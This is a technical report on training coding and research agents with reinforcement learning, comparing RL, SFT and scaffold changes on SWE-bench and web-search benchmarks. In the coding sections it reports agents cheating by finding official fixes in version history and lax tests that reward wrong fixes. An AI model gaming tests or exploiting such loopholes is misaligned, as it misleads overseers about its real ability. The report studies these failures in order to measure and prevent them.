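# Open reports on training research and coding agents end to end with reinforcement learning

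## What end-to-end training of an agent means and how its effect can be measured

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it submits an answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward. In end-to-end agentic RL, a lab lets an agent attempt whole tasks, scores the final result, and adjusts the model so that attempts that scored well become more likely. A single model learns every step, from the first search to the final answer, from that score.

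During 2025, several labs published how they trained agents with RL. Some of the agents repair software (Meta's SWE-RL, and DeepSWE from Agentica and Together AI), others answer research questions by searching the web (Moonshot's Kimi-Researcher, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch), and a few are general-purpose models (Moonshot's Kimi K2, DeepSeek's models). The finished agents' scores are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell how much of each score came from RL, because labs usually change other things too when they train an agent.

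### The loop and the scaffold

A common form of the loop is ReAct, which the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) sets out formally. At each step the model writes a thought and an action, the environment returns an observation, and all three join the text that the model reads at the next step. One complete attempt, or rollout, is then a sequence of thoughts τ, actions a and observations o:

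(τ₀, a₀, o₀, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_T, a_T)

The last action is the answer, which for a coding agent is a change to some code. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent with four tools, which let it run a shell command, search the files, view or edit a file, and submit. In a rollout on a bug report, the agent might first search for the function the report mentions, then write a short script that reproduces the bug, and dozens of steps later edit the code and submit the change.

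The scaffold (called the "harness" in some papers) is everything around the model that turns it into an agent: the prompts, the tools, the limits, and the code that runs the loop. The limits are easy to overlook, and they differ between teams. Alibaba's team allowed 128 tool calls and 128,000 tokens of text per task when it tested its agent, while Together AI allowed 100 steps and 64,000 tokens.

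### Three ways to a better agent

A developer can make an agent much better by improving the scaffold and leaving the model alone. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits in its own tests of coding agents. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores rose significantly when it retested key models.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model instead. The developer collects good attempts, often from a stronger model, and trains the model to predict them token by token. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, had a large DeepSeek model attempt 5,000 travel-planning requests, kept the 1,198 attempts that succeeded and were in the right format, and trained much smaller Qwen models on those. A model trained this way learns what a competent attempt looks like,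 but its training data doesn't include its own mistakes and their consequences.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the RL method that most of these labs adapted, describes SFT and RL in one scheme. Every method shifts the probability of the tokens in some text, and a coefficient sets how far and in which direction. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed collection and the coefficient is always 1. In RL, the text is the current model's own attempts, good and bad, and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be negative.

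Some methods fall between imitation and full RL. A developer can let a model attempt tasks, then train it to imitate only the successful attempts. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments on a small mathematics model, this worked better when the attempts came from the continually updated model than when they all came from the original one. Full RL, which also makes failed attempts less likely, worked better still.

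### One update, step by step

The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Suppose the agent makes eight separate rollouts to fix a software bug. For each rollout, a checker runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Two of the eight rollouts receive a reward of 1.

The mean reward of the group is 2/8 = 0.25. Each rollout's advantage is its own reward minus that mean, so the two successes get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the six failures get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The training program then changes the model's weights to make the tokens in the successful rollouts more likely, in proportion to 0.75, and the tokens in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to 0.25. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far at once. The agent then makes new rollouts with the updated model, and the cycle repeats. Together AI did this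 for 64 tasks at a time, or 512 rollouts per round.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a successful agent wasted ten steps in the wrong file, those steps also get +0.75, and a correct diagnosis in a failed rollout gets −0.25. Training corrects for this only over many rollouts, because helpful steps appear more often in the successful ones. This way of assigning credit is crude, and it gets cruder as tasks get longer.

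The calculation has to exclude text in the rollout that the model did not write, such as search results, file contents and error messages. This text sits in the same stream as the model's own words, so training code multiplies each token's contribution by 1 if the model produced it and by 0 if it came from outside. According to *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025), a search agent trained without this mask would learn to write search results instead of learning when and how to search.

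The arithmetic above omits a step in the original GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, dividing by 0.433 would turn +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected that this gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. GRPO also divides by the length of the response, which softens the penalty on long wrong answers. The paper's version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. Together AI and Alibaba also did not divide by the standard deviation.

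Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the exact effect of dividing by the standard deviation when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of G rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. The update points from the failed rollouts towards the successful ones, and its strength is σ with the division and σ² without it. For a group with two successes in eight, the update is 87% as strong as for an even split with the division and 75% as strong without it. For one success in eight, the figures are 66% and 44%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, says that with the division, the largest advantages go to tasks where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. That is true of a single success in eight, whose advantage is 2.65, but an even split still produces the strongest update.

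### Why the starting model must sometimes succeed

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the group mean (0 or 1), so every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from such a group, although its rollouts take as much compute as any others.

If the model solves a task with probability p, a group of G rollouts has a p^G + (1 − p)^G chance of being silent. With eight rollouts, that chance is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, 66% for one it solves 5% of the time, and 99% for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 215,000 mathematics problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

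Many practices in agentic RL follow from this. Alibaba's team had its model attempt every candidate task before RL began, removed those it always failed or always solved, and kept updating the set as the model improved. Together AI tried two other collections of coding tasks and saw limited gains, often because the agent failed every attempt at a task. Wu and colleagues compared training sets using a 3-billion-parameter model. Its success rate was 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks, 45.3% after easy tasks alone, and 25.9% after hard tasks alone.

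A model that never succeeds needs something else, such as SFT, easier tasks or partial credit, before RL can improve it. The starting model is therefore part of the explanation for any result. Researchers disagree about whether RL can, over many updates, create ability that the starting model lacked.

### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, and careful labs average it over several runs. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If the agent solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so

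pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that solves a task in 5% of attempts (p = 0.05) has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.56, of solving it at least once in 16 attempts (k = 16).

The formula applies to a single task and gives a badly wrong result when used with the average pass rate of a whole benchmark. DeepSWE had a pass@1 of 42.2% on its main coding benchmark, from which the formula predicts a pass@16 of 99.98%, but Together AI measured 71.0%. The prediction is too high because the tasks vary widely in difficulty, and all sixteen attempts failed on 29% of them.

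Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate pass@k. The evaluator makes n attempts at each task, with n at least k, and counts the c that succeed. The estimate is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a success. It equals 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. They also pointed out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. Users have no such oracle, so pass@16 measures what the agent can solve in 16 attempts but is a poor guide to what a user would get.

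### What would isolate the effect of RL

Measuring the effect of training requires, at minimum, comparing the starting model and the trained model in the same scaffold, with the same prompts, tools, limits, and number of attempts per task. Even then, some other training on similar tasks might have worked just as well. Ruling that out requires a control, such as the same starting model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on tasks of the same kind.

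Wu and colleagues used nearly this design. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, starting RL from the SFT model. They tested the models in the same ReAct scaffold on 1,000 tasks from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the agent must plan a trip that meets a budget and other constraints.

| Model size (parameters) | Starting model | After SFT | After SFT and RL, reward only for full success | After SFT and RL, best reward tried |
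|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 6.9% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 12.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% |

The table is good evidence that RL added a lot to these particular SFT models, but weaker evidence that RL beats SFT in general, because the team deliberately kept the SFT stage small. SFT used 1,198 recordings, while RL used about 40,000 rollouts (five passes through 1,000 tasks, with eight rollouts per task). The table doesn't show how well SFT on 40,000 recordings would have worked. The gain was also somewhat narrow, since the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.7% on seven question-answering benchmarks after RL with the reward for full success, down from 41.9% after SFT.

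When a comparison is looser than this, several other things can look like an effect of RL.

If the "before" score was measured without tools and the "after" score with them, part of the gap comes from the tools. R&D World (2026) lists scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that show how much the setup alone can change a result. The model scored 59.0% on one exam without tools and 64.5% with them. On a web-search benchmark, it scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents.

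Training may also have fixed the format of the answers. A model can know how to do a task and still score near zero because it misuses the tool syntax or is given an unfamiliar prompt template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* showed that an ill-fitting template sharply lowered a small mathematics model's starting score. RL then raised the score to about 40%, roughly what the model reached after RL with no template, so the gain from RL looked much larger with the template. The near-zero starting scores in the TravelPlanner table may partly reflect the same problem, which is another reason to measure the gain from the SFT column.

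Some reported scores come from choosing the best of several attempts. Together AI's headline score of 59% for DeepSWE came from making sixteen attempts and using other models and generated tests to choose among them. The same weights scored 42.2% in one attempt. A score's label does not always make this clear. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* uses "Pass@1" for the best of three runs, though its main results are averages of the three.

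The effect of distilled data is probably the hardest of these to separate from that of RL. If a lab trains a model on recordings from a stronger model and then applies RL, the difference in performance between the original model and the finished agent includes the effects of both stages. The lab can separate them only by also testing the model after the first stage, before RL begins.

### Three benchmarks and where they stand

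SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task is a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the agent's change fixes it. By June 2026 the best score in R&D World's table was 95.5%, for Claude Mythos 5. The benchmark's official leaderboard has a version that runs all models in the same simple agent so that they can be compared fairly (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

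In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, engineers found flaws in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The company also got every frontier model it tested to reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks, a sign that the models had seen these tasks in training. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

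About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, yet a model that scores 95.5% fails only about 22. It must have solved at least 60 or so tasks that the auditors thought nearly unsolvable as written. The auditors may have been too strict, but it seems more likely that the model remembered the original fixes for at least some of these tasks.

If the 2025 coding agents saw benchmark fixes during pretraining, this distorts their absolute scores more than the differences between scores before and after RL, because the starting model and the trained model share the same pretraining. The differences could still be distorted, because RL might teach a model to make better use of a fix it has already seen.

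Humanity's Last Exam is a set of academic questions from subject experts. The answers are short, and a computer can grade them, but a quick web search will not find them. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 55.5% in the company's own tests. Scores are higher with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for OpenAI's own model.

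BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models well. It is still useful for comparing a smaller agent before and after training, such as Tongyi DeepResearch, which scored 43.4% in 2025 and so had plenty of room to improve.

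## Coding agents: Meta's SWE-RL and Agentica's DeepSWE

Software repair suits RL because a computer can score a fix by running the project's tests. The hard part is setting up thousands of old projects so that their tests run. Meta's SWE-RL, published in February 2025, avoided this work by running no code during training. DeepSWE, published that July, trained an agent on thousands of tasks with working tests.

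### SWE-RL: repairing code in a single step

DeepSeek-R1 had just shown that RL with automatic rewards could improve a model's reasoning in mathematics and competitive programming. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) tried to do the same for ordinary software work. Their data came from pull requests, which developers on GitHub use to propose changes to a project. They copied 4.6 million repositories, combined them with GitHub's activity log from 2015 to August 2024, and filtered the result to about 11 million merged pull requests. They left out every repository that SWE-bench uses. For RL they selected pull requests that fixed a bug described in a linked issue.

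The model receives the issue and the full text of the files that the developer changed, plus some related files that needed no change. Without the extra files, models in earlier trials learned to edit every file they saw. The model reasons about the problem and writes its edits in a fixed search-and-replace format. A response in the wrong format scores −1. Any other response scores between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text matches the developer's fix. Training started from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and ran for 1,600 GRPO updates, each on 32 issues with 16 responses per issue.

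Wei and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, 1 for an exact match with the developer's fix and 0 for anything else. The average reward was still about zero when training ended, because programmers can write the same fix in many ways. Most groups of responses must have had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Text similarity avoids that problem, but it gives a low score to a correct fix that looks different from the developer's.

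SWE-RL is not agentic RL, because the model never searches a project, runs a test or sees the effect of an edit during training. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation and name agentic RL as future work. When they evaluate the model, a fixed pipeline called Agentless Mini calls it separately to choose files, write edits and write tests that reproduce the bug.

### How much of the gain was formatting

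The fairest measurement in the paper isolates the repair step. Each model received the right files and wrote one edit for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The untrained Llama was also tested a second time, with a majority vote over 20 answers. The last column below shows the issues solved divided by the share of answers in the correct format.

| Model | Correct format | Issues solved | Solved, among correctly formatted |
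|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, vote over 20 | 44.6% | 16.6% | 37% |
| After SFT | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| After RL | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

RL probably taught the model more than the format, although the last column, taken at face value, suggests otherwise. The untrained model may have followed the format mainly on short, simple edits, which are also easier to get right.

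The SFT model is a better baseline for the RL model. It learned from the same pull requests, with example reasoning written by Llama itself, and it handles the format as well as the RL model does. SFT accounts for 24.2 of the 29.4 points between the untrained model and the RL model. Some of that gain may reflect better repair, but the remaining 5.2 points can't come from better formatting. Each score comes from a single run over 500 tasks and has a standard error of about 2 points, so RL is likely, but not certain, to have an advantage over this SFT control.

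For the headline score of 41.0%, the model wrote 500 candidate edits for each issue. The pipeline ranked them with the help of tests that the model had also written, then submitted the top-ranked edit. With 20 candidates the score was 33.6%, and with 160 it was 40.0%. The paper's main results include no score for the untrained Llama in this pipeline, so the 41.0% is little evidence of how much RL helped.

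Wei and colleagues also report that RL on bug fixes improved the model in five other areas, while SFT made it worse on average. The safest conclusion from the detailed results is narrower: RL harmed the model's existing abilities less than SFT did. On CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, RL raised the two scores from 60.5% to 71.6% and from 61.9% to 75.5%, but SFT also raised them, to 68.4% and 75.1%. On a mathematics benchmark graded with a strict rule about answer format, RL raised the score by 10.5 points and SFT lowered it by 9.2. When the grader accepted a second common format, the scores were 70.9% for Llama, 71.7% after SFT and 73.7% after RL. On programming with libraries, RL left both scores unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 2.7 and 4.8 points.

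### Does repair training help an agent?

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) tested whether training a model to write better edits also makes it a better agent. They trained it on single-step repair, with another language model judging the edits. Its score rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in Agentless Mini, and from 49.8% to 50.8% in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold in which the model runs the whole loop itself. They take the OpenHands gain as a sign that repair skill carries over, but a gain of one point could easily be chance.

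*Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports a larger difference, but its control is weaker because the two models differ in size. A 72-billion-parameter model trained first on the separate steps of a repair pipeline and then on 5,016 recordings of an agent scored 48.6%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same recordings without the first stage scored 40.2%.

### DeepSWE: RL on whole attempts

Agentica, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with Together AI to train DeepSWE from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They used 4,500 bug-fixing tasks with runnable tests from the R2E-Gym collection, excluding tasks from any project that appears in SWE-bench Verified. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if the final code passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Training ran for 200 updates and roughly 100,000 rollouts, which took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

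One of the team's changes to GRPO is to exclude from the update every rollout that hits a limit on text, steps or time before the agent submits, whatever its score. Suppose the agent fixes the bug in its first ten steps, doesn't notice, and spends the other ninety editing unrelated files. If the tests still pass, the rollout earns a reward of 1. Without this change, training would make the ninety useless steps more likely too, because all the rollout's tokens share one advantage. Together AI found that such habits accumulate until the reward collapses. Excluding cut-off rollouts means the agent gets credit only for work it chose to submit. In a comparison using the smaller Qwen3-14B, this prevented or delayed the collapse.

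Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) solved the same problem differently in *SWE-Master*. Early in training, about 20% of rollouts ran out of budget, and 24.3% of those already contained a working fix. They therefore submit the agent's unfinished code and give it half the usual reward if it passes.

DeepSWE's pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%. The validation curve that shows this rise credits an attempt only if the agent submits its answer, so the agent may have improved partly by learning to finish in time. The basic result seems repeatable. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also applied RL alone to Qwen3-32B on 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks and raised its score from 24.4% to 39.4%. The two teams share a senior author, so they aren't fully independent.

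"Only reinforcement learning" describes just the training that the DeepSWE team added. According to the model card for Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, the team started from Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on. Qwen3-32B had already been post-trained to reason at length before answering, and neither the card nor the blog post describes that training. The earlier training seems to have mattered, because RL with the thinking mode off brought only limited improvement.

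On two task collections, the agent too often failed every attempt. The team also tried RL on four versions of Qwen3-32B that had first imitated recordings of Anthropic's Claude models, and none improved after 100 updates. Song and colleagues, however, did get gains from RL after SFT. Their 32-billion-parameter model went from 57.8% to 61.4% and their 4-billion-parameter model from 27.6% to 33.4%. They had selected tasks that the teacher models solved only some of the time, which may be why their models could still learn from RL.

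### The same starting model with SFT alone

In February 2026 Together AI, one of DeepSWE's two makers, published *CoderForge-Preview*, which reports that the same starting model, Qwen3-32B, scored 59.4% pass@1 in OpenHands after SFT and no RL. That is 17 points above DeepSWE's single-attempt score and slightly above its best-of-16 score. The SFT data came from recordings of Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger Alibaba model, making 258,000 attempts at 51,000 tasks. Together AI kept the 155,000 attempts that passed the tests. Generating the data cost about $130,000.

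The announcement describes the result as "23.0% above the base model". The untrained model would have scored 36.4% in OpenHands if that means percentage points, far better than in DeepSWE's scaffold, or about 48% if it means a relative gain. Neither figure fits other measurements. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 23.2% for the untrained Qwen3-32B, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists the same figure for OpenHands. Most likely, 23.0% was the starting score itself, in which case SFT added about 36 points.

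The untrained model therefore scored about 23% in both scaffolds, so comparing the two trained models is fairer. Some of CoderForge's lead may still be inflated. Together AI removed training tasks that duplicated benchmark tasks but, unlike the DeepSWE team, did not exclude all tasks from the benchmark's projects. An agent can also sometimes find the official fix in a project's version history, which is a known loophole in the benchmark. Tao and colleagues closed it, and their model still reached 52.6% with SFT alone, using 18,000 recordings from the same teacher. DeepSWE's score dates from before the loophole became widely known in September 2025.

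SFT had a large advantage in this comparison. CoderForge used eleven times as many tasks as DeepSWE and a teacher fifteen times the size of the student, while DeepSWE had no teacher. The teacher may also have learned its skills through agentic RL, in which case SFT would be passing on the results of RL, but Together AI doesn't say how Alibaba trained it. Even so, a developer could take Qwen3-32B further by imitating a strong open model than DeepSWE did through RL, although a lab that already has the strongest model has no better one to imitate.

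### Arctic-SWE: a cleaner comparison

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Snowflake and several universities, offers the cleanest measurement so far of what RL adds to a coding agent. The team tested two small Qwen3.5 models before and after RL in the same scaffold, with four attempts per task. The results include two versions of SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark.

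| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro v1 | SWE-bench Pro v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before RL | 47.4% | 25.0% | 37.9% |
| 4B, RL on unchanged R2E-Gym tasks | 62.0% | 38.3% | 60.5% |
| 4B, RL on curated tasks | 65.0% | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| 9B, before RL | 56.2% | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| 9B, RL on curated tasks | 65.7% | 39.6% | 70.2% |

Formatting explains less of the results in this evaluation than it might in others, because an agent that writes a malformed tool call gets an explanation and can continue, and the tests run even if it never submits. To prevent cheating, the team deleted the later version history and blocked internet access. Without these precautions, another Qwen model cheated in 19 of 60 trial attempts at SWE-bench Pro, which raised its score from 50% to 65%.

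The design has weaknesses. The team used SWE-bench Verified to choose which checkpoint to report, which slightly inflates the scores on that benchmark, though the gains on SWE-bench Pro are about as large or larger. Most comparisons rest on a single training run, and sampling settings differ somewhat between checkpoints. The team also didn't include a matched SFT control. The nearest substitute is a Qwen3.5-4B that another developer trained on recordings, which scored 55.0% in a similar scaffold.

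Much of the paper is about why RL on agents so often goes wrong. Liu and colleagues trained the 4B model repeatedly on 160 tasks that it could sometimes solve. With a sound training method, the model should learn to solve nearly all of them. Two public training recipes reached about 70% and then became unstable. One cause was that the scaffold repaired malformed tool calls, so when the rollout went on to succeed, training reinforced the malformed call. The success rate reached 95.8% after the team withheld reward from such rollouts and fixed several mismatches between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model.

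### When the tests reward a wrong fix

Tests are a better reward than text similarity only if they reject bad fixes. Liu and colleagues checked 21,099 training tasks from R2E-Gym and two other public collections. In 17,861 of them, the tests failed on the original code and passed on the official fix, which is all the usual check requires.

The team then had a model read each task and write plausible but wrong fixes, like those a hasty programmer might write from the issue alone. The team scored these fixes with the same program that gives rewards during training. In 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks, or 30%, a wrong fix earned the full reward. By subtraction, about 990 of those tasks came from R2E-Gym, the collection behind DeepSWE. In another 17.6% of tasks, the tests were too strict, for instance rejecting correct fixes that differed from the official one.

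A model judged which fixes were wrong, so some of these judgments may be mistaken. The search could also miss a wrong fix that passes, which would make 30% an underestimate. The best evidence that lax tests are a problem comes from training. The team strengthened the tests for 4,889 of the lax tasks, then trained one model with the old tests and one with the new. The model trained with the new tests reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 updates, even though it appeared to master more of its training tasks.

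Curating the whole set raised the 4B model's final score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.0% to 65.0% but did not improve its overall scores on SWE-bench Pro.

### RL against scaffolds and repeated attempts

The table compares gains on SWE-bench Verified from RL with those from other changes. CoderForge's starting score comes from Tao and colleagues.

| Change | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
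| RL, Qwen3-32B (Together AI, DeepSWE) | 23% | 42.2% | 19 |
| RL, Qwen3-32B (Cao and colleagues) | 24.4% | 39.4% | 15.0 |
| RL, Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged tasks (Liu and colleagues) | 47.4% | 62.0% | 14.6 |
| RL after SFT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Song and colleagues) | 57.8% | 61.4% | 3.6 |
| SFT, Qwen3-32B (Tao and colleagues) | 23.2% | 52.6% | 29.4 |
| SFT, Qwen3-32B (Together AI, CoderForge) | about 23% | 59.4% | about 36 |
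| Best of 16 attempts, DeepSWE (Together AI) | 42.2% | 59.0% | 16.8 |
| Best of 8 attempts, after SFT and RL (Song and colleagues) | 61.4% | 70.8% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o, from SWE-agent to Agentless (scores listed by Wei and colleagues) | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |

Choosing the best of 16 attempts raised DeepSWE's score nearly as much as RL did. To help choose, the team trained a verifier on correct and incorrect fixes. Raising the limit on rollout length beyond 32,000 tokens helped less, adding at most 2 points.

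Changing the scaffold can affect a model's score as much as RL does, but the effect depends on how different the scaffolds are. GPT-4o scored 15.6 points higher in a fixed pipeline than in an early agent loop. The difference between two mature agent scaffolds is much smaller. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that the same 32-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% in OpenHands and 62.4% in SWE-agent.

Training can also make a model dependent on its scaffold. Liu and colleagues report that FrogNano, another version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with RL, scored 61.5% in its own scaffold and 56.4% in a different one. A comparison made only in the training scaffold may therefore overstate the improvement a user would see in other scaffolds.

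## Research agents: Moonshot's Kimi-Researcher and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch

A research agent searches the web, reads pages and submits an answer. The training program usually checks only whether that answer matches a stored one, because there is no test suite to run. Moonshot and Alibaba both trained agents this way in 2025 and presented end-to-end training as an alternative to designing the research process by hand.

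### The argument against hand-built workflows

A developer can build a research agent as a workflow by giving several copies of a model different roles, such as planner and searcher, and writing prompts that pass work between them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) says that workflows are effective, but that each one suits a particular version of the model and needs manual updates whenever the model or its environment changes. It also objects to SFT because recordings of good attempts depend on the tools in use when they were made, and because long tasks are hard to label.

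Alibaba's team chose the plain ReAct loop, citing "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the RL researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. If that holds for agents, better models will make elaborate prompts and rigid structures obsolete.

Both labs still had to design how the agent manages its context, the text it can read at once. Moonshot found that an agent without such management can exceed its limit within ten steps. Its context manager keeps important information and discards unneeded documents, which extends a rollout to more than 50 steps. In one mode, Alibaba's agent reads only the question, its own running report, and the latest tool call and result at each step, rather than its full history. It then updates the report and chooses its next action.

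These mechanisms don't tell the agent how to research a topic, so they are less restrictive than a workflow. But engineers still decide what kind of memory the agent has, and that choice greatly affects scores.

### Kimi-Researcher

Moonshot released Kimi-Researcher in June 2025. The agent has a search tool that runs several queries in parallel, a text-based browser and a tool for running code. On average, it takes 23 steps and explores more than 200 URLs per task. Moonshot generated the training questions automatically and designed some of them to be impractical to answer without a particular tool.

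The main training method was REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO that makes a rollout's tokens more likely in proportion to the reward. Moonshot rewarded the final result but gave less credit to the earlier steps of a successful rollout. If the rollout has T steps and a final reward r, step i receives

r × γ^(T − i)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.95 as an example. The first step of a 10-step success earns 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, while the first step of a 20-step success earns 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. The last step earns 1 in both cases. Training therefore favours opening moves that lead to a quick success.

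Under this rule, if the agent already has the right answer, an extra search to confirm it lowers the reward for every earlier step. Huawei Cloud's *SearchArt* (2026) describes a later search agent with a different reward for length. That reward is highest for rollouts that use between 20% and 70% of the allowed turns and negative for those that stop very early or run very long.

Kimi-Researcher scored 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 8.6%, and Moonshot attributes the gain "almost entirely" to end-to-end RL. The comparison doesn't establish how much RL contributed, because Moonshot describes the starting model only as an internal version of its k-series and doesn't say whether it had tools when it scored 8.6%. If the attribution is right, the gain is one of the largest from RL in any of these reports.

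The starting model's 8.6% would be low for an agent with tools. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* lists a score of 18.1% for Moonshot's general-purpose Kimi K2 as a ReAct agent. The starting model probably had no tools or used them badly. If it had none, part of the gain comes from adding them. If it used them badly, better prompts or a short SFT stage might have produced some of the same gain, but Moonshot doesn't report testing either.

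The agent's pass@4 was 40.17%, so it got many questions right in some attempts and wrong in others. Without a pass@4 for the starting model, we can't tell whether RL taught the agent to answer new questions or made it more reliable on questions it could already answer sometimes.

An early experiment by Moonshot AI also suggests that the result depends partly on the scaffold. A model trained with context management took 30% more steps than one trained without it and performed better, though Moonshot doesn't say how much better.

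Moonshot said it planned to release both the pretrained and RL-trained models in the following months, which would have let outsiders run the missing comparison. *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another Alibaba agent, still lists Kimi-Researcher as proprietary. This suggests, but does not prove, that Moonshot had not released the weights by then.

### Tongyi DeepResearch

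Alibaba published far more about its agent, including the weights. It started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a pretrained model with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of which are active for each token.

The team started with mid-training, in which it continued next-word training on synthetic examples of planning a search, drawing conclusions from messy tool results and choosing between possible next steps. Ordinary web text contains few examples of an agent at work, and the team argues that with post-training alone, the model would have to learn too much at once. The team also included some ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's general abilities.

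Then, in the SFT stage, the model imitated successful attempts by strong open models, some recorded with the full ReAct history and others with the running report. The team generated the questions from networks of linked facts, then made the clues vaguer to make the questions harder. To answer one question, the model must identify a cavalry unit only from clues such as a mineral discovery and a commemorative coin, then find which regiment it swapped with in the 1930s.

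In the RL stage, a rollout earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The team gave no bonus for correct formatting, because SFT had already taught the model the format. Like the DeepSWE team, it excluded some failed rollouts from the updates, such as those that reached the length limit without an answer, because training on all the failures had made the model unstable.

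During training, a background process tested recent versions of the model on the full collection of questions and saved those that had become moderately difficult. When the reward stopped rising, or after a set number of updates, the team replaced questions in the training set that the model had mastered with saved ones.

On the live web, a failed search can make a sensible decision look like a bad one. To reduce this problem, the team cached results, retried failed calls and switched to backup services when necessary. It tested changes to the training method more cheaply on an offline copy of Wikipedia.

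Finally, the team merged several variants of the same base model, each with different strengths, by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The released agent is therefore a merged model rather than the last checkpoint of an RL run, which makes it even harder to tell what RL contributed.

The team reports these scores, using only the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam for its own agent:

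| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenAI o3 | OpenAI Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.9% | 24.9% | 26.6% |
| BrowseComp | 43.4% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 46.7% | 58.1% | 42.9% |

These were strong results for a small open model. The agent scored lower than o3 on both versions of BrowseComp, although the team writes that it "consistently surpasses" other systems, including o3.

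The report's text and tables give no benchmark score for the model after SFT and before RL. The reported reward rose during RL, but the questions kept changing, so early and late rewards aren't directly comparable. The team also compares the finished agent with its base model on mathematics and factual questions. The base model had no tools in that comparison, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of training.

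### Scores before and after RL

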